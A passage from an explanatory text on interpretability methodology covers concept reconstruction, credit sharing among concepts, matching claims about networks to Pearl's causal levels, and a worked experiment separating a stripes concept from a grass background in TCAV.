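The fidelity error is the typical change in the output when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones, and $L$ is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the activations. If $L$ is 4 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the other two errors can't exceed 0.4. A good reconstruction guarantees that the list contains enough information, but not that its items are the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data show how much the items can differ from the true features even when the reconstruction is good. TCAV tests one chosen concept at a time and doesn't rebuild the activations, so it doesn't guarantee that its concepts contain enough information.

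Even when a list of concepts is complete, the output may not divide neatly among them. If the output is the product of two concept values, 2 and 3, then setting either to zero lowers it from 6 to 0, so each concept seems to contribute 6, for a total of 12. Adding either concept alone to a blank input leaves the output at 0, so the contributions total 0. Kůr and colleagues prove that such contributions add up exactly to the rebuilt output when that output is a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant. Otherwise, a statement such as "stripes contributed 60%" depends on the rule for sharing credit as well as on the network.

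### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks into the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. If activations predict refusal, the evidence supports "refusal is decodable from this layer". If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, it supports "intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions". Neither result identifies *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model might be able to produce the same behaviour. The same reasoning gives a limit for each kind of evidence about concepts:

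| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the concept from new inputs | The concept is decodable from this layer | Whether anything later depends on it |
| A description predicts when a feature is active | The description separates inputs that activate it from inputs that don't | What the feature does to the output |
| Conceptual sensitivity is positive | A tiny step along this direction raises the logit for these inputs | Whether the direction isolates the concept |
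| Removing a direction does more harm than removing random ones | The output depends on something that the direction carries | Whether that is the named concept |
| Steering produces the concept | The direction can control this behaviour | Whether the network normally uses it that way |
| Changing the concept in the input changes the output | The output depends on the concept for inputs like these | Which part of the network is responsible |
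| The listed concepts predict the whole output | The list contains enough information | Whether the network uses the listed concepts |

Joshi and colleagues applied their scheme to 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They assigned levels partly by verb, so "encodes" could count as a strong claim even where the writers meant only that a probe had detected the concept. The result is therefore better evidence of loose language than of false findings.

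They also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without special data. This seems too pessimistic for some questions about a single input. A doctor can't both give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same moment, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same photograph, once with a changed activation, and compare the results. It is harder to determine what the network would have done if the *animal* had been plain, because someone has to decide what else in the photograph would have been different.

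### An experiment that could settle a disputed case

If *striped* has a high TCAV score for "zebra", the network may use stripes, or the CAV may have picked up grass instead, much as the CAV for *red* may have picked up triangles.

To settle it, they could make four versions of each picture, with the same animal either striped or plain and standing on either grass or sand. Suppose the average zebra logits are as follows:

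| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 9 | 5 |
| Plain | 5 | 1 |

Stripes raise the logit by 4 on both backgrounds, and grass also raises it by 4, so both analysts are partly right. If the network used only grass, the two rows would be the same.

To test whether the CAV carries the effect of stripes, they can rerun the striped picture on grass, replacing only its activation along the CAV with the value from the plain picture on grass. If the logit falls from 9 to 5, the CAV carries the whole effect. If it falls only to 8, the CAV carries about a quarter. They should also put the striped picture's value into the plain one and see whether the logit rises from 5 to 9. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both ways because a part of the network that can produce an effect isn't always necessary for it.

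Making the same replacement along random directions shows how much any change of that size is likely to affect the logit. Swapping values between two striped pictures that differ only in background should have almost no effect. If it changes the logit, the CAV also encodes the grass in the background. If removing the stripe value hardly lowers the logit, a new probe on the altered activations can show whether the layer contains a second copy of the stripe information. The analysts should agree beforehand on what result would count against each of their views, and then repeat the test on animals and backgrounds that were not used to find the CAV.

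The two halves of the experiment can give conflicting results. If painting out the stripes lowers the logit but replacing the value along the CAV doesn't, some other part of the network uses the stripes. If steering along the CAV raises the logit but adding stripes to the picture doesn't, the direction affects the output, but *striped* is the wrong name for it.
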